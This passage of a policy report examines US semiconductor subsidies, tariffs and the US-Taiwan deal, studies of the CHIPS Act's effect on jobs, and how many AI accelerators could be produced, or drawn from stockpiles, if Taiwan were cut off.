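The Act also created a tax credit, which involves much less negotiation than the grants do. An eligible company that starts building a chip plant by the end of 2026 can claim 35 percent of its qualifying investment in the plant, whether or not it has a grant. In 2025 Congress raised the rate from 25 percent, but property that entered service before 2026 still gets the lower rate.

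The illustrative fab cost $13 billion to build in Arizona and $10 billion in Taiwan. If all the spending qualified, a 35 percent credit would cut the Arizona cost by $4.55 billion, to $8.45 billion. A 25 percent credit would cut it to $9.75 billion. In this example, either credit more than covers the extra cost of building in Arizona, though Taiwan has tax breaks of its own and a credit doesn't make construction faster.

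TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, less than four weeks before the deadline for starting construction. The company has not said that the deadline determined the date, and a ceremony alone does not qualify a plant for the credit. But with billions of dollars at stake for each fab, TSMC probably considered the deadline when it scheduled the groundbreaking.

Since 2025 the Trump administration has asked some companies for shares in return for their awards. USA Rare Earth, which makes magnets, gave the government shares worth $277 million for a $277 million award. On those terms, the owners are no better off than if they had sold the shares to another investor. Such an award can help a company that struggles to raise money, but it gives a financially healthy one little reason to build somewhere more expensive. GlobalFoundries, however, said in August 2025 that the government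 had taken no stake in it.

Lutnick has also pressed companies to invest more for each dollar of grant. In June 2025 he told a Senate committee that grants of 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". The Congressional Research Service found that TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more, while Samsung's award was 12.8 percent of its planned spending. TSMC's grant stayed at $6.6 billion while its planned investment rose from $65 billion to $265 billion, so the grant fell from about 10 percent of the plan to 2.5 percent. The 4 percent target does not count the tax credit, which grows with a company's qualifying spending.

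### What the auditors found

By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded for plants. Intel had received $7.865 billion of that. The other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent, of the $23.3 billion awarded to them.

Intel got its money early because the August 2025 deal that gave the government its stake also removed Intel's remaining milestones. Under the deal, the department treats Intel's six projects as complete because Intel had already spent as much on eligible costs as the award was worth. But the award was partly for the Ohio site, where Intel doesn't expect to open a fab until 2030.

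The government's shares in Intel rose in value from $8.9 billion at the time of the deal to $44.6 billion in mid-July 2026, but the government gave up its main way of making Intel finish the plants.

The original system seems to be working for the other companies. GAO found that 11 of them had reached 24 milestones, all by the due dates and about half by the expected dates. Another 125 milestones remained, nine of them past their expected dates. One company, which GAO doesn't name, persuaded the department to push two projects back by two years so it could add a third elsewhere and open it sooner. That may have been sensible, but it means the department sometimes changes the timetable to fit a company's plans, which limits the timetable's influence on those plans.

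By July the department had made awards for 49 projects at 24 companies. GAO counts 33 projects in chip manufacturing, 11 in materials and nine in packaging and test, with some projects counted in more than one group. One of the nine, which received a $3 million award, packages power semiconductors and has little to do with AI. Amkor and SK hynix, whose planned American plants matter more for accelerators, can together get up to about $1.4 billion in grants and loans. TSMC can get $11.6 billion for its wafer fabs.

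Packaging research has fared worse. In January 2025 the department awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. It began reconsidering the awards that May and stopped paying one recipient, which kept meeting its milestones until it gave up in February 2026. The department ended another award in April, and in July it was still deciding about the remaining two.

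These were small parts of a much larger cut to research. The department has cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress provided for research and development. The largest was $7.4 billion for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national semiconductor research centre. The department said the government had broken federal law in creating Natcast, and the Justice Department agreed. GAO criticised the department for changing course without a detailed plan for meeting its legal obligations, which include strengthening American packaging.

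### A tariff with a large exemption

A subsidy makes an American plant cheaper, while a tariff makes the foreign alternative more expensive. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty under Section 232 aimed at accelerators. It applies to three customs categories of data-processing machines and their parts, and only to logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

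The duty also has seven exemptions, including one for US data centres. Most accelerators that stay in the United States go to data centres, so that exemption removes most of the tariff's effect. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao 2026) reports that importers paid little or no duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026. If all those units had fallen within the covered ranges, the duty at 25 percent would have been about $36 billion.

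Without the exemption, the duty could outweigh the cost of moving. The duty on a Blackwell accelerator valued at $30,000 would be $7,500. If every part of production cost 30 percent more in the United States, making the entire accelerator there, including memory and packaging, might add about $1,900 to its cost.

But a company has to decide years before it can avoid the duty. A fab started now would open around mid-2030 if it took as long as TSMC's first one in Arizona, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Let p be the chance that the duty will still apply once the plant is running. Moving pays if

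p × $7,500 > $1,900

or if p is above about 25 percent. A company that expects the next president or Congress to drop the duty might reasonably stay where it is. In the meantime American buyers would simply pay it, because no domestic plant could supply them. Even Nvidia's Arizona dies would come back from packaging in Taiwan as imports, and would owe the duty unless the rules gave credit for American wafers.

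The administration has been discussing a broader tariff all year. The January proclamation allowed for duties on more chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. A Commerce Department report due on July 1 was supposed to inform the decision on the data-centre exemption, but the department had not published it by late August.

In September, Lutnick promised a "targeted, thoughtful" policy that would spare companies that build in the United States and charge those that don't. A week earlier, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026), Politico had reported that one option would extend duties to laptops, game consoles and servers, and another would set separate rates and quotas for different countries. A duty on servers would matter a lot for accelerators because most enter the country already installed in servers.

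The broader tariff was still a threat in early December. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that after the groundbreaking in Phoenix, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry.

A separate American proposal for duties of up to 25 percent on Korean goods exempts those already covered by Section 232, including semiconductors, as 안 (2026) points out in the South Korean trade paper ETNews. The exemption applies even though the proposal's justification cites Samsung and SK hynix's large share of the memory market.

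### The January 2026 deal with Taiwan

The US-Taiwan deal links tariff relief to new American capacity. Under terms the Commerce Department published in January, a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

Suppose TSMC builds a fab in Arizona that can process 100,000 wafers a year. During construction, it can import chips from 250,000 wafers duty-free. After the fab opens, that allowance falls to 150,000 wafers, but TSMC can make another 100,000 in Arizona, so its duty-free supply is still 250,000. The lower allowance is therefore a smaller penalty for finishing the fab than the drop of 100,000 suggests.

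If American capacity is U, a company can sell U + 1.5U in the United States without paying. The share it has to make there is

U / 2.5U = 40 percent

A company that makes in the United States less than 40 percent of what it sells there would owe a reduced duty on some of the rest. Lutnick has been demanding the same percentage, although he has applied it to several different totals.

The deal is a better-designed incentive than a plain tariff because companies get relief as soon as they start building. But duty-free imports are worth little to a company whose customers are already exempt, so for accelerators bound for US data centres, the deal mainly protects against a tariff that may come later. The deal would also have to pass the benefit on to importers, since they pay the duty and TSMC often isn't the importer.

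The deal includes $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring over more of the supply chain. The January terms describe the second sum as credit guarantees, which are promises to cover loans if borrowers don't repay them. Lutnick said at the time that the first sum included $100 billion TSMC had already pledged in 2025, so the deal can't have caused all of that investment.

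When TSMC pledged another $100 billion in July 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce called it a result of the deal. In the same press release, TSMC's C.C. Wei thanked the administration but said the investment was to support "strong multi-year demand" from American customers. The department and Wei both had reasons to choose their explanations, and both explanations may be partly true.

### What happened to hiring

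*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen 2025; also issued as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in January 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the act's effect. It measures the effect on jobs, using quarterly employment records for US counties from 2015 to early 2025. It compares counties that had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech employers but no chip facilities. It also compares counties that had fabs with counties that had only other chip facilities, such as design offices.

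Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of a policy as

(T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

where T is average chip employment in the counties the policy should affect and C is the average in the comparison counties. Subtracting the second change is meant to remove anything that affected both groups, such as the recovery from the pandemic. In their preferred version, the economists weighted the comparison counties so that employment there had followed a similar path before the policy.

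The estimated gain was 110 jobs per county in the first comparison and 180 in the second, about 12 percent in both cases. Multiplying by the number of counties gives 15,000 to 16,000 chip jobs nationally. Most of the increase came before the Act passed. Employment started rising around June 2021, when the Senate approved an earlier version of the law, and had levelled off by the time Joe Biden signed the final one in August 2022.

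Erten and colleagues think companies hired early because they expected the subsidies. Shares in chipmakers with American plants rose unusually fast on May 19, 2021, the day after Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate bill. That November, the head of SkyWater, a foundry in Minnesota, told investors he was confident that the law would pass and described talks about expanding the company's fab.

In a comment published with the paper, the economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich shows that the comparison counties contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Neither comparison group ever had more than 3,000 chip workers in total, so the second part of the formula is close to zero. The estimate is therefore essentially the average growth in counties that already made chips, which could have many causes. The records also omit counties where publishing a figure would reveal one company's employment. Those counties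 had about a quarter of the industry's workers in May 2021.

Chodorow-Reich then compared national chip employment with employment in other high-tech industries, and found that chip employment did grow unusually fast after May 2021. He is less sure that the Act was responsible, because there was a global chip shortage at the time. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already severe in late 2020, months before the hiring began, and that Canada's chip industry had no similar increase. But employment in Germany followed much the same path as in the United States, once Chodorow-Reich removed jumps caused by changes in how German statisticians classify factories.

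He also suggests that the shortage made companies expand and the promise of subsidies made them do it in America. This fits SkyWater's remarks well and seems the most believable account of 2021.

The job gains may not have lasted. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* reports that national chip employment stayed between about 200,000 and 205,000 through 2024, then fell to about 190,000 by early 2025. The hiring is also weak evidence about accelerators, since no American fab was making their dies in volume in 2021.

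*Where the CHIPS Fall*, a paper by Wu and Liu that the Boston Fed published in August 2026, is the other study with a comparison group and is closer to the subject. It covers Maricopa County, Arizona, where both TSMC and Intel have been building. For each industry, Wu and Liu chose the 40 most similar counties that met their criteria and weighted them to match Maricopa's earlier path.

| Study | Comparison | Main result |
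|---|---|---|
| Erten and colleagues, first design | 149 counties with chip facilities, 752 other high-tech counties | 110 more chip jobs per county |
| Erten and colleagues, second design | 83 counties with fabs, 66 with only other chip facilities | 180 more chip jobs per county |
| Wu and Liu | Maricopa County, weighted average of similar counties | No measurable net change in chip manufacturing jobs; about 16,800 more in construction and supply |

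Construction and supply jobs in Maricopa County rose well above the level in the comparison counties, but chip manufacturing jobs did not. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people by early 2025, but Intel's job cuts roughly offset those hires. Most of the added supply jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services. Arizona's imports of chemicals, metal products and machinery from Taiwan also rose relative to those of other states, which suggests that the fabs still bought many of their supplies from Taiwan.

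Wu and Liu start their measurement with TSMC's groundbreaking in April 2021, so they estimate how the investment affected the county, not whether TSMC would have invested without government intervention. They also estimate a cost of about $550,000 in grants per job. That looks too high, because the $14.5 billion of grants in their calculation appears to include all of Intel's award, some of which was for Ohio and Oregon. A government that wants a secure supply of chips may not mind that a fab employs few people.

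### AI demand explains the later plans better than the first ones

The dates of TSMC's announcements help to separate the effect of policy from the effect of AI demand.

| Date | TSMC's Arizona plan | Policy at the time | AI demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | One fab, $12 billion | Officials pressing TSMC to build; no subsidy law | Small |
| December 2022 | Second fab, $40 billion in total | CHIPS Act signed four months earlier | ChatGPT released days earlier |
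| April 2024 | Third fab, $65 billion | Preliminary terms for a $6.6 billion grant | High, with packaging scarce |
| March 2025 | $100 billion more | Trump threatening chip tariffs | High |
| July 2026 | $100 billion more | Six months after the US-Taiwan deal | Higher than TSMC could meet |

Policy is a better explanation for TSMC's first two fabs than the AI boom, which came too late to have caused them. TSMC announced one before the boom and the other within days of ChatGPT's release. When it announced the first in May 2020, no subsidy law existed, but the announcement referred to a commitment of support from the federal government and Arizona. TSMC could still have cancelled the project if Congress had refused to pay. GlobalFoundries was more open about waiting for subsidies. In January 2022, local media reported that it was holding back construction plans for a second fab in New York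 until the Act passed.

Demand explains the size of TSMC's later plans much better than its grant does. The grant did not grow when the company's planned investment rose from $65 billion to $265 billion, and its customers were desperate for more chips. But demand does less to explain why some of the new fabs are in Arizona, where Wei says construction takes at least twice as long. Without government intervention, TSMC would probably put most new fabs in Taiwan. Revelio Labs' *Is the Chips Act Achieving Its Objectives?* (2025) found some sign of this in job advertisements. The American share of postings by the Act's main beneficiaries rose after it passed, then fell as TSMC expanded in Taiwan to meet AI demand.

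Taiwan's shortages of engineers and land would have pushed some production abroad anyway, though not necessarily to the United States. Since 2020 TSMC has opened new sites in the United States, Japan and Germany, and all three governments offered large subsidies. This suggests that TSMC expects subsidies for building abroad. It doesn't prove that the subsidies were necessary, because a company with several governments competing for its fabs has reason to ask for money even if it would have built without it.

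Customers may also have pushed TSMC towards Arizona. Apple and Nvidia can advertise American-made chips, and a second production site protects them if Taiwan is cut off. The threat of tariffs gives them another reason to ask for Arizona wafers, so some of the customer pressure on TSMC is indirect government pressure.

On this evidence, policy probably brought TSMC to Arizona, and AI demand probably accounts for most of the growth in its plans since 2023. The effect of the tariff threats is the hardest to judge because the $200 billion that TSMC pledged under Trump is largely for plants it has barely started.

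The end of the tax credit may provide better evidence. If Congress lets it lapse and companies start as many American fabs in 2027 and 2028 as before, the credit was probably paying for plants they would have built anyway. If companies instead start many fabs in late 2026 and few in the next two years, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might only have brought forward projects they were already planning.

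### Objections to subsidies and to tariffs

The CHIPS Act programme paid most companies only after they reached a milestone. Trump described it poorly in March 2025, when he told Congress to get rid of the Act and complained that companies took the money and didn't spend it. His complaint better fits the terms his administration later gave Intel.

A more serious complaint is that the government subsidizes fabs that firms would build anyway. Suppose grants and credits cover 35 percent of a project's cost. If firms would have made half of the investment without them, each extra dollar of investment costs taxpayers 70 cents. Supporters can reply that this may still be worth paying, because a secure supply of chips benefits the public in ways TSMC can't charge for.

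Economists also disagree about the form subsidies should take. Erten and colleagues note that grants give the government more control over the total cost and can help new companies that have little taxable income. But officials choose who gets them, which invites political favouritism. Tax credits follow fixed rules, but nobody knows in advance how much companies will claim.

Grants also depend on the government keeping its word. By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no public case of the government withdrawing or reducing an award for a plant. But the department canceled most of its research awards, which might make companies trust its future promises less.

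The main objection to a broader tariff is that it would tax the data centres the administration wants to encourage. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity, Stan reports. Its members would pay much of the duty, so the estimate is probably too high. But the duty would make accelerators more expensive years before new American plants could replace the imports.

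Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times doubt that tariffs alone can reshape such an international industry (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*). China has an interest in saying so, but the long delay between starting a fab and selling its chips supports the point.

Defenders of tariffs answer that the threat has cost almost nothing so far and that companies have responded with enormous investment pledges. They can also point out that Lutnick's version would exempt companies that build in the United States, so the duty would fall mostly on those that refused. This is a good argument for threatening a tariff, but the threat will weaken if the exemption stays in place. Imposing the tariff would make the threat credible again, but American companies would bear the cost.

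Other American policies can undo what subsidies and tariffs achieve. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York to make flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers. It hoped to pay for them partly with revenue from an expanded factory in Dalian, China. The US government did not grant export licences for the American equipment the factory needed, and Solidigm dropped the New York plants.

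## How many accelerators could be made if Taiwan were cut off

If a blockade or a war stopped all shipments from Taiwan in late 2026, the world outside Taiwan and China could probably make about 5 percent of the accelerators it would normally get. By the end of the decade, the figure might be anywhere from 5 to just over 20 percent. Both estimates are rough and depend mostly on packaging. They also assume that plants in South Korea, Japan, Malaysia and the United States keep working, which is optimistic for a war, since it could damage some of those plants too.

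### The scarcest step

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory, packaging and a final test, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Let W, P, T and M be the capacity outside Taiwan for wafers, packaging, testing and memory, each as a share of what normal production needs. Then

output ≤ the smallest of W, P, T and M

Suppose wafer supply were at 20 percent of normal need, packaging at 5 percent, testing at 10 percent and memory at 100 percent. Output would be at most 5 percent of normal need. A second fab that doubled wafer supply to 40 percent would add nothing, because three-quarters of the existing wafers already could not be packaged. Doubling packaging capacity would double output to 10 percent, but any further increase would require more testing capacity as well.

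Actual output can be lower than the maximum the rule gives, because the steps must also be compatible with each other. If Intel lines made up 3 of the 5 percentage points of packaging capacity and every available die was designed for TSMC's CoWoS process, output would be 2 percent.

### What the rest of the world could make in late 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and estimates for the end of 2026 differ a lot. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce estimate of 120,000 to 140,000, and forecasts that supply will still be about 10 percent short of demand.

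Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers and about 560,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or roughly 0.7 logic wafers for each CoWoS wafer. If that ratio still holds, normal accelerator production at the end of 2026 needs roughly 65,000 to 100,000 logic wafers a month.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is the only one outside Taiwan making dies for leading accelerators in volume, and its output is uncertain. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. AppleInsider reports 90,000 to 100,000 wafers without giving a period, which would be about 8,000 a month if the figure is annual and a little over 30,000 if it is quarterly.

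If every wafer from the Arizona fab went to accelerators, the fab could cover between 8 and 46 percent of normal need. Its planned output of 20,000 wafers a month would cover about a quarter. Apple and AMD would have to give up their share, and the dies would be for Blackwell or older designs, since the fab can't make Rubin.

Packaging is much scarcer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, finds no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging process at a comparable scale or yield. TSMC's competitors have only around 10 percent of advanced packaging for AI chips, and some of their lines are in Taiwan too.

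Amkor is the most important packaging contractor if Taiwan is cut off, because its most advanced packaging plants are in South Korea. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) forecasts that the CoWoS-like capacity of its Taiwanese competitors ASE and SPIL will pass Amkor's for the first time in 2027, so Amkor is presumably still ahead. But server processors are filling many of the contractors' lines, because TSMC reserves its own for accelerators. If about half of the contractors' 10 percent share is outside Taiwan, packaging there could meet 5 percent of normal need, with a plausible range of 2 to 10 percent.

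Nobody publishes test capacity by country. Contractors usually test what they package, so testing outside Taiwan is probably at least as plentiful as packaging.

Memory production would fall, but Samsung, which makes its own base dies and has a third of the market, could alone supply far more than the remaining packaging lines could use. SK hynix would run out of the HBM4 base dies it gets from TSMC, though it could still make the older HBM3E, which Blackwell uses. Micron would lose its Taiwanese plants and keep its Japanese ones.

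| Step | Late 2026 | 2028–2030 | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 8–46% | 22–65% | Fair, if accelerators get every wafer |
| Advanced packaging | 2–10% | 5–22% | Weak |
| Final test | 5–20% | 10–30% | Assumed |
| High-bandwidth memory | 33–90% | 40–95% | Fair |
| Most that could be finished | 2–10% | 5–22% | No better than the packaging estimate |

The accelerators made this way would also be older models. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s meant for China. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, and its die is made with the same family of processes that the Arizona fab runs. An H200 with an Arizona die, Korean memory and Korean packaging is probably the most realistic accelerator to make without Taiwan today. Because each H200 is much slower than a Rubin, 5 percent of the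 usual number of packages would provide well under 5 percent of the usual computing power.

Samsung could raise the number of accelerators made without Taiwan. It is already part of Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues, and a chip that it both made and packaged in South Korea would not depend on Taiwan for the two scarcest steps. But the total would not rise much unless Samsung had far more customers with designs ready for its process.

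### What new plants could add by 2028 to 2030

The share of packaging capacity left after a cutoff depends on growth in Taiwan as well as abroad. Chen reported in July that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of Taiwanese reporting, gives 260,000 by 2028. If packaging outside Taiwan stayed at 6,000 wafers a month, its share would fall from about 5 percent now to a little over 2 percent by 2028.

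At 260,000 CoWoS wafers, normal production would need about 185,000 logic wafers a month. PolicyRisk gives TSMC's second Arizona fab a target of 50,000, with 30,000 on the 3-nanometre node and 20,000 on the older one. The 20,000 matches the first fab's planned output, so 50,000 is probably the total for both fabs. TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2* (2025) supports this reading. Intel's fab can reportedly process twice as many wafers as TSMC's first Arizona fab and about as many as the first two together, which would make those two roughly equal in size.

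Two Arizona fabs producing 20,000 to 30,000 wafers each would cover 22 to 32 percent of the 2028 need. Adding a third Arizona fab and the second Kumamoto fab, each with the same output, would raise this to between 43 and 65 percent. Demand will probably keep growing after 2028, so the upper figure is likely too high.

The packaging estimate involves more guesswork, because TSMC and Amkor haven't said how many accelerators their Arizona plants will be able to package. In a poor case, TSMC's plant isn't running yet and everyone else packages 13,000 wafers a month, or 5 percent of the normal total. In a good case, TSMC's plant packages 20,000 a month, Amkor's 10,000 and existing lines in Asia 11,000. Intel might add the equivalent of 17,000, based on a ceiling of 200,000 a year that the website Live in the Future gives without explanation. The total would be 58,000 wafers a month, or 22 percent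 of normal.

A middle result of 12 percent would be about 31,000 wafers a month. That is not far below the 35,000 to 40,000 that TSMC had capacity for at the end of 2024, when OpenAI and its competitors were already training very large models. It would fall severely short of demand in 2029 but would still be enough to make a lot of accelerators.

### What Arizona still gets from Taiwan

All of these figures assume that plants outside Taiwan could keep running without it. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) found that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not yet set up in Arizona, and that the fab there still relied largely on engineering and supplies from Asia. About 87 percent of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan.

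Staffing is probably a smaller problem than that percentage suggests. Many of the experienced engineers in Arizona came from Taiwan and would still be in Arizona after a blockade began, but they could no longer call the larger teams in Taiwan that developed the process. A mature process such as N4 can run for a long time without updates. Losing that support would do much more harm at a 3-nanometre fab where engineers were still trying to raise the yield in 2027.

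TSMC also makes most of its advanced masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer, in Taiwan. A fab could keep making its current chips with the masks it already has, but making a new design or switching a phone chip line to accelerators would require a new set.

A shortage of chemicals could stop production sooner. Wccftech's *TSMC’s US Chipmaking Costs Can Be 30% Higher*, citing the bank Macquarie, reports that TSMC couldn't find qualified American suppliers while preparing its Arizona fab, so it shipped sulfuric acid from Taiwan, and the shipping cost more than the acid. Chip companies surveyed by BIS, the US export-control bureau, named 78 chemicals they were worried about obtaining, with sulfuric acid at the top of the list (BIS, 2023). The United States makes plenty of ordinary sulfuric acid, but fabs need it extremely pure.

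The supply has improved since then. Chang Chun, a longtime TSMC supplier, has put $300 million into an Arizona plant for high-purity chemicals, and Sunlit Chemical has built one for fluoride compounds, according to iClarified (2026). But TSMC told the US government that the equipment and materials it imports were not available in America in the necessary quantity or quality (All About Industries' *TSMC Questions Arizona Investments Should the U.S. Stick to Tariff Plans*). TSMC was arguing against tariffs on those imports, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. Some of the imports come from Japan and Europe and would still arrive if Taiwan were cut off.

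The scarcest-step rule also applies inside a fab, so an Arizona plant with 99 of the 100 materials it needs can't make chips. A missing spare part can stop production too, but the main toolmakers are Dutch, American and Japanese, so most parts could still reach Phoenix if those companies don't depend on Taiwanese subcontractors for them.

A partial loss of output in Arizona wouldn't matter much at first, because packaging would be the tighter limit. If the fab could cover a quarter of normal need and supply shortages halved that, it would still make more than twice as many dies as packaging plants with capacity for 5 percent of normal need could use. On these figures, the fab's output would have to fall by more than 80 percent before the number of finished accelerators dropped.

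Weak points in packaging would do more harm. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes interposers, has one fab in Singapore but most of its fabs in Taiwan. A Korean packaging line that got its interposers from Taiwan would stop when they ran out. The small boards under the packages are less of a worry, because Japan's Ibiden is a major supplier. Packaging-equipment firms are often small Taiwanese companies closely tied to TSMC. Konrad Young, a former TSMC executive, told Domino Theory that moving abroad would be harder for these firms than for TSMC.

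Servers need other chips as well. Chiam and colleagues point out that the main processor and the network switches in a Rubin rack also use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Intel's processors could replace some of these in older designs, but a company with many accelerators and no switches couldn't build a large cluster.

### How long stocks would last

Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished products. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80 percent of the total inventory relates to data-centre accelerators. Applying that share to the finished products gives $6.2 billion to $7 billion of finished accelerators.

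The four big designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia accounted for 70 percent of that spending, it used about $3 billion of components a month, so its finished accelerators would have lasted about two months. At the faster pace of late 2025, they would have lasted six or seven weeks. The stock included H200s that Nvidia had set aside for China, reportedly about 700,000.

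Another $8.8 billion was unfinished work. Epoch AI assumes 70 percent of this had already reached packaging, so most of it was probably in Taiwan and would be lost or stuck there. The remaining $3.8 billion was raw materials, largely memory, which would be little use until someone could package it.

Nobody could set up a new packaging line in two months. Equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive in normal times, and Live in the Future estimates that bringing a new line up to tens of thousands of wafers a month takes 12 to 18 months under ideal conditions. Governments could give chip companies priority for equipment and pay for night shifts, but some of the toolmakers would be cut off in Taiwan.

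Moving an existing design to a different packaging process would probably take longer still. Engineers would have to change the connections on the dies, order new masks, run wafers through a fab for several months, and test the new packages for reliability. This might take 18 months if the first attempt worked. Designers who had done the work before a crisis would be much better off. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon and Google are already adopting Intel's EMIB to different degrees. These designs may be more valuable to a security planner than another wafer fab.

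Accelerator output would probably fall close to zero once stocks ran out, recover to a few percent of normal within a year as Korean lines switched from other products, and grow slowly after that.

### Accelerators already installed

If a cutoff reduced accelerator production by 95 percent, the world's installed computing power would still grow slightly, because existing machines would keep running. Suppose the world has 100 units of installed compute and would add another 100 in a normal year. With only 5 percent of production left, the total after a year would be 105 units, about half of the 200 that AI companies had planned for.

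The gap widens each year. If additions would normally have doubled to 200 in the second year, the total would have reached 400. With 5 percent of the normal additions in both years, it reaches 115.

Some machines also fail. If 5 percent of the original stock broke down in the first year and could not be repaired, the new accelerators would only replace the losses and the total would stay at 100. Owners could slow the losses by keeping old machines they would otherwise have scrapped and by taking parts from broken ones. Better software would also let the same hardware do more work.

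A cutoff would therefore do the most harm to plans that depended on growth. A company could keep serving its current users with its current models for years, but it would struggle to train a model that needed ten times as much compute unless it took compute away from other work.

### What past disruptions show

No disruption has yet stopped most accelerator production, so the evidence comes from smaller events.

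The January 2025 earthquake in southern Taiwan damaged partly processed wafers in TSMC's fabs. The company's losses from that month's earthquakes were about 0.6 percent of its revenue for the quarter. It kept its revenue forecast, though it expected to finish near the bottom of the range. The earthquake is good evidence that the fabs can survive a moderate shock and make up the lost work. But the buildings, staff, power and suppliers were all still available afterwards, and some of them wouldn't be in a blockade or a war.

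The dispute over Nexperia later that year is a closer match. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips for cars. It fabricates many of them in Europe but sent around 70 percent of those to China for packaging. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of important company decisions, China blocked exports from the packaging plant. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico, cut production in the United States and Canada, and estimated the cost to its yearly operating profit at about ¥150 billion ($1 billion).

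Having the wafers in Europe didn't help the carmakers, and Arizona would be in the same position if Taiwan stopped packaging the dies made there. The danger is probably greater for accelerators than it was for car chips in the dispute, because other companies make similar car chips and many plants can package them. China also began to allow exports again within about five weeks. A physical blockade might end as quickly, but a war probably wouldn't.

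In 2025 an outage at a plant run by the industrial gas company Linde sent impure gas into TSMC's Arizona fab and ruined wafers. TSMC runs its own gas supply in Taiwan but buys from Linde in Phoenix. Patel and colleagues cite the journalist Tim Culpan's account that the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. The outage may not explain the whole fall, since TSMC was also spending on expansion. But it shows that one bad input can ruin wafers in Arizona even when nothing is wrong in Taiwan, and that a new site has fewer ways to cope.

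The 2026 shortage of memory and 3-nanometre wafers is evidence of who gets chips when there aren't enough. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI products would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, leaving less for phones and PCs. They calculated that moving a quarter of the phone makers' 2026 wafers to accelerators would allow about 700,000 more Rubins to be made, if there was enough memory and packaging.

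After a cutoff, AI companies would probably outbid Apple for Arizona's wafers in the same way, or the US government would assign the wafers to them. That supports counting all of Arizona's output in the estimates above. Diverting these wafers would leave fewer chips for phones, but it would add very few accelerators without more packaging capacity.

### Stockpiles compared with new plants

A stockpile is available on the first day of a crisis and then runs out. A plant supplies less at any moment but keeps going. If a reserve holds K months of normal supply, and plants outside Taiwan can make a share s of normal supply, then over a cutoff of T months the reserve provides more when

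K > s × T

In any cutoff shorter than 20 months, a reserve equal to two months of normal supply would provide more accelerators than plants that can make 10 percent of normal supply. Stockpiles therefore deserve more weight than the public debate gives them. Most of the blockades that planners discuss would last weeks or months, so even a good set of new plants would provide less than a modest stockpile.

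At the 2025 rate of spending, a reserve of two months of components for the four big designers would have cost about $8.7 billion, compared with the $7 billion Amkor plans to spend on its whole site in Peoria. The reserve would cost far more now because production has grown. A government that bought finished accelerators at Nvidia's prices might pay four or five times what they cost to make.

Stockpiled accelerators also lose value as they go out of date. The owner could avoid most of that loss by selling the oldest ones and replacing them with new ones. Every accelerator would then reach its data centre two months late, a delay that AI companies would strongly dislike but could survive.

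A stronger objection to storing finished accelerators is that, while supply is short, someone could be using them, and an accelerator installed in a data centre outside Taiwan survives a cutoff just as well. A government that wants more compute in a crisis would usually do better to have the machines installed and agree in advance on who gets to use them. Storage makes more sense for spares and network switches, which can keep existing clusters running.

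Stockpiling parts can be cheaper, but it helps only if those parts would otherwise run short. A stockpile of Arizona dies would cost under $1,000 per accelerator at the wafer prices used earlier, but it would be almost worthless in a crisis today because Arizona already makes more dies than plants outside Taiwan could package. Interposers for the Korean lines, HBM4 base dies for SK hynix and several months of high-purity chemicals for Phoenix would be better purchases.

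No affordable reserve would cover a cutoff lasting several years. New plants would then provide nearly all the supply, along with trained people and working equipment to build on. To prepare for that case, the next billion dollars would do the most good in packaging, because packaging capacity, at 12 percent of normal need, would still be well below the wafer capacity that TSMC expects to have outside Taiwan by 2028.

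## Whether moving production changes who has computing power

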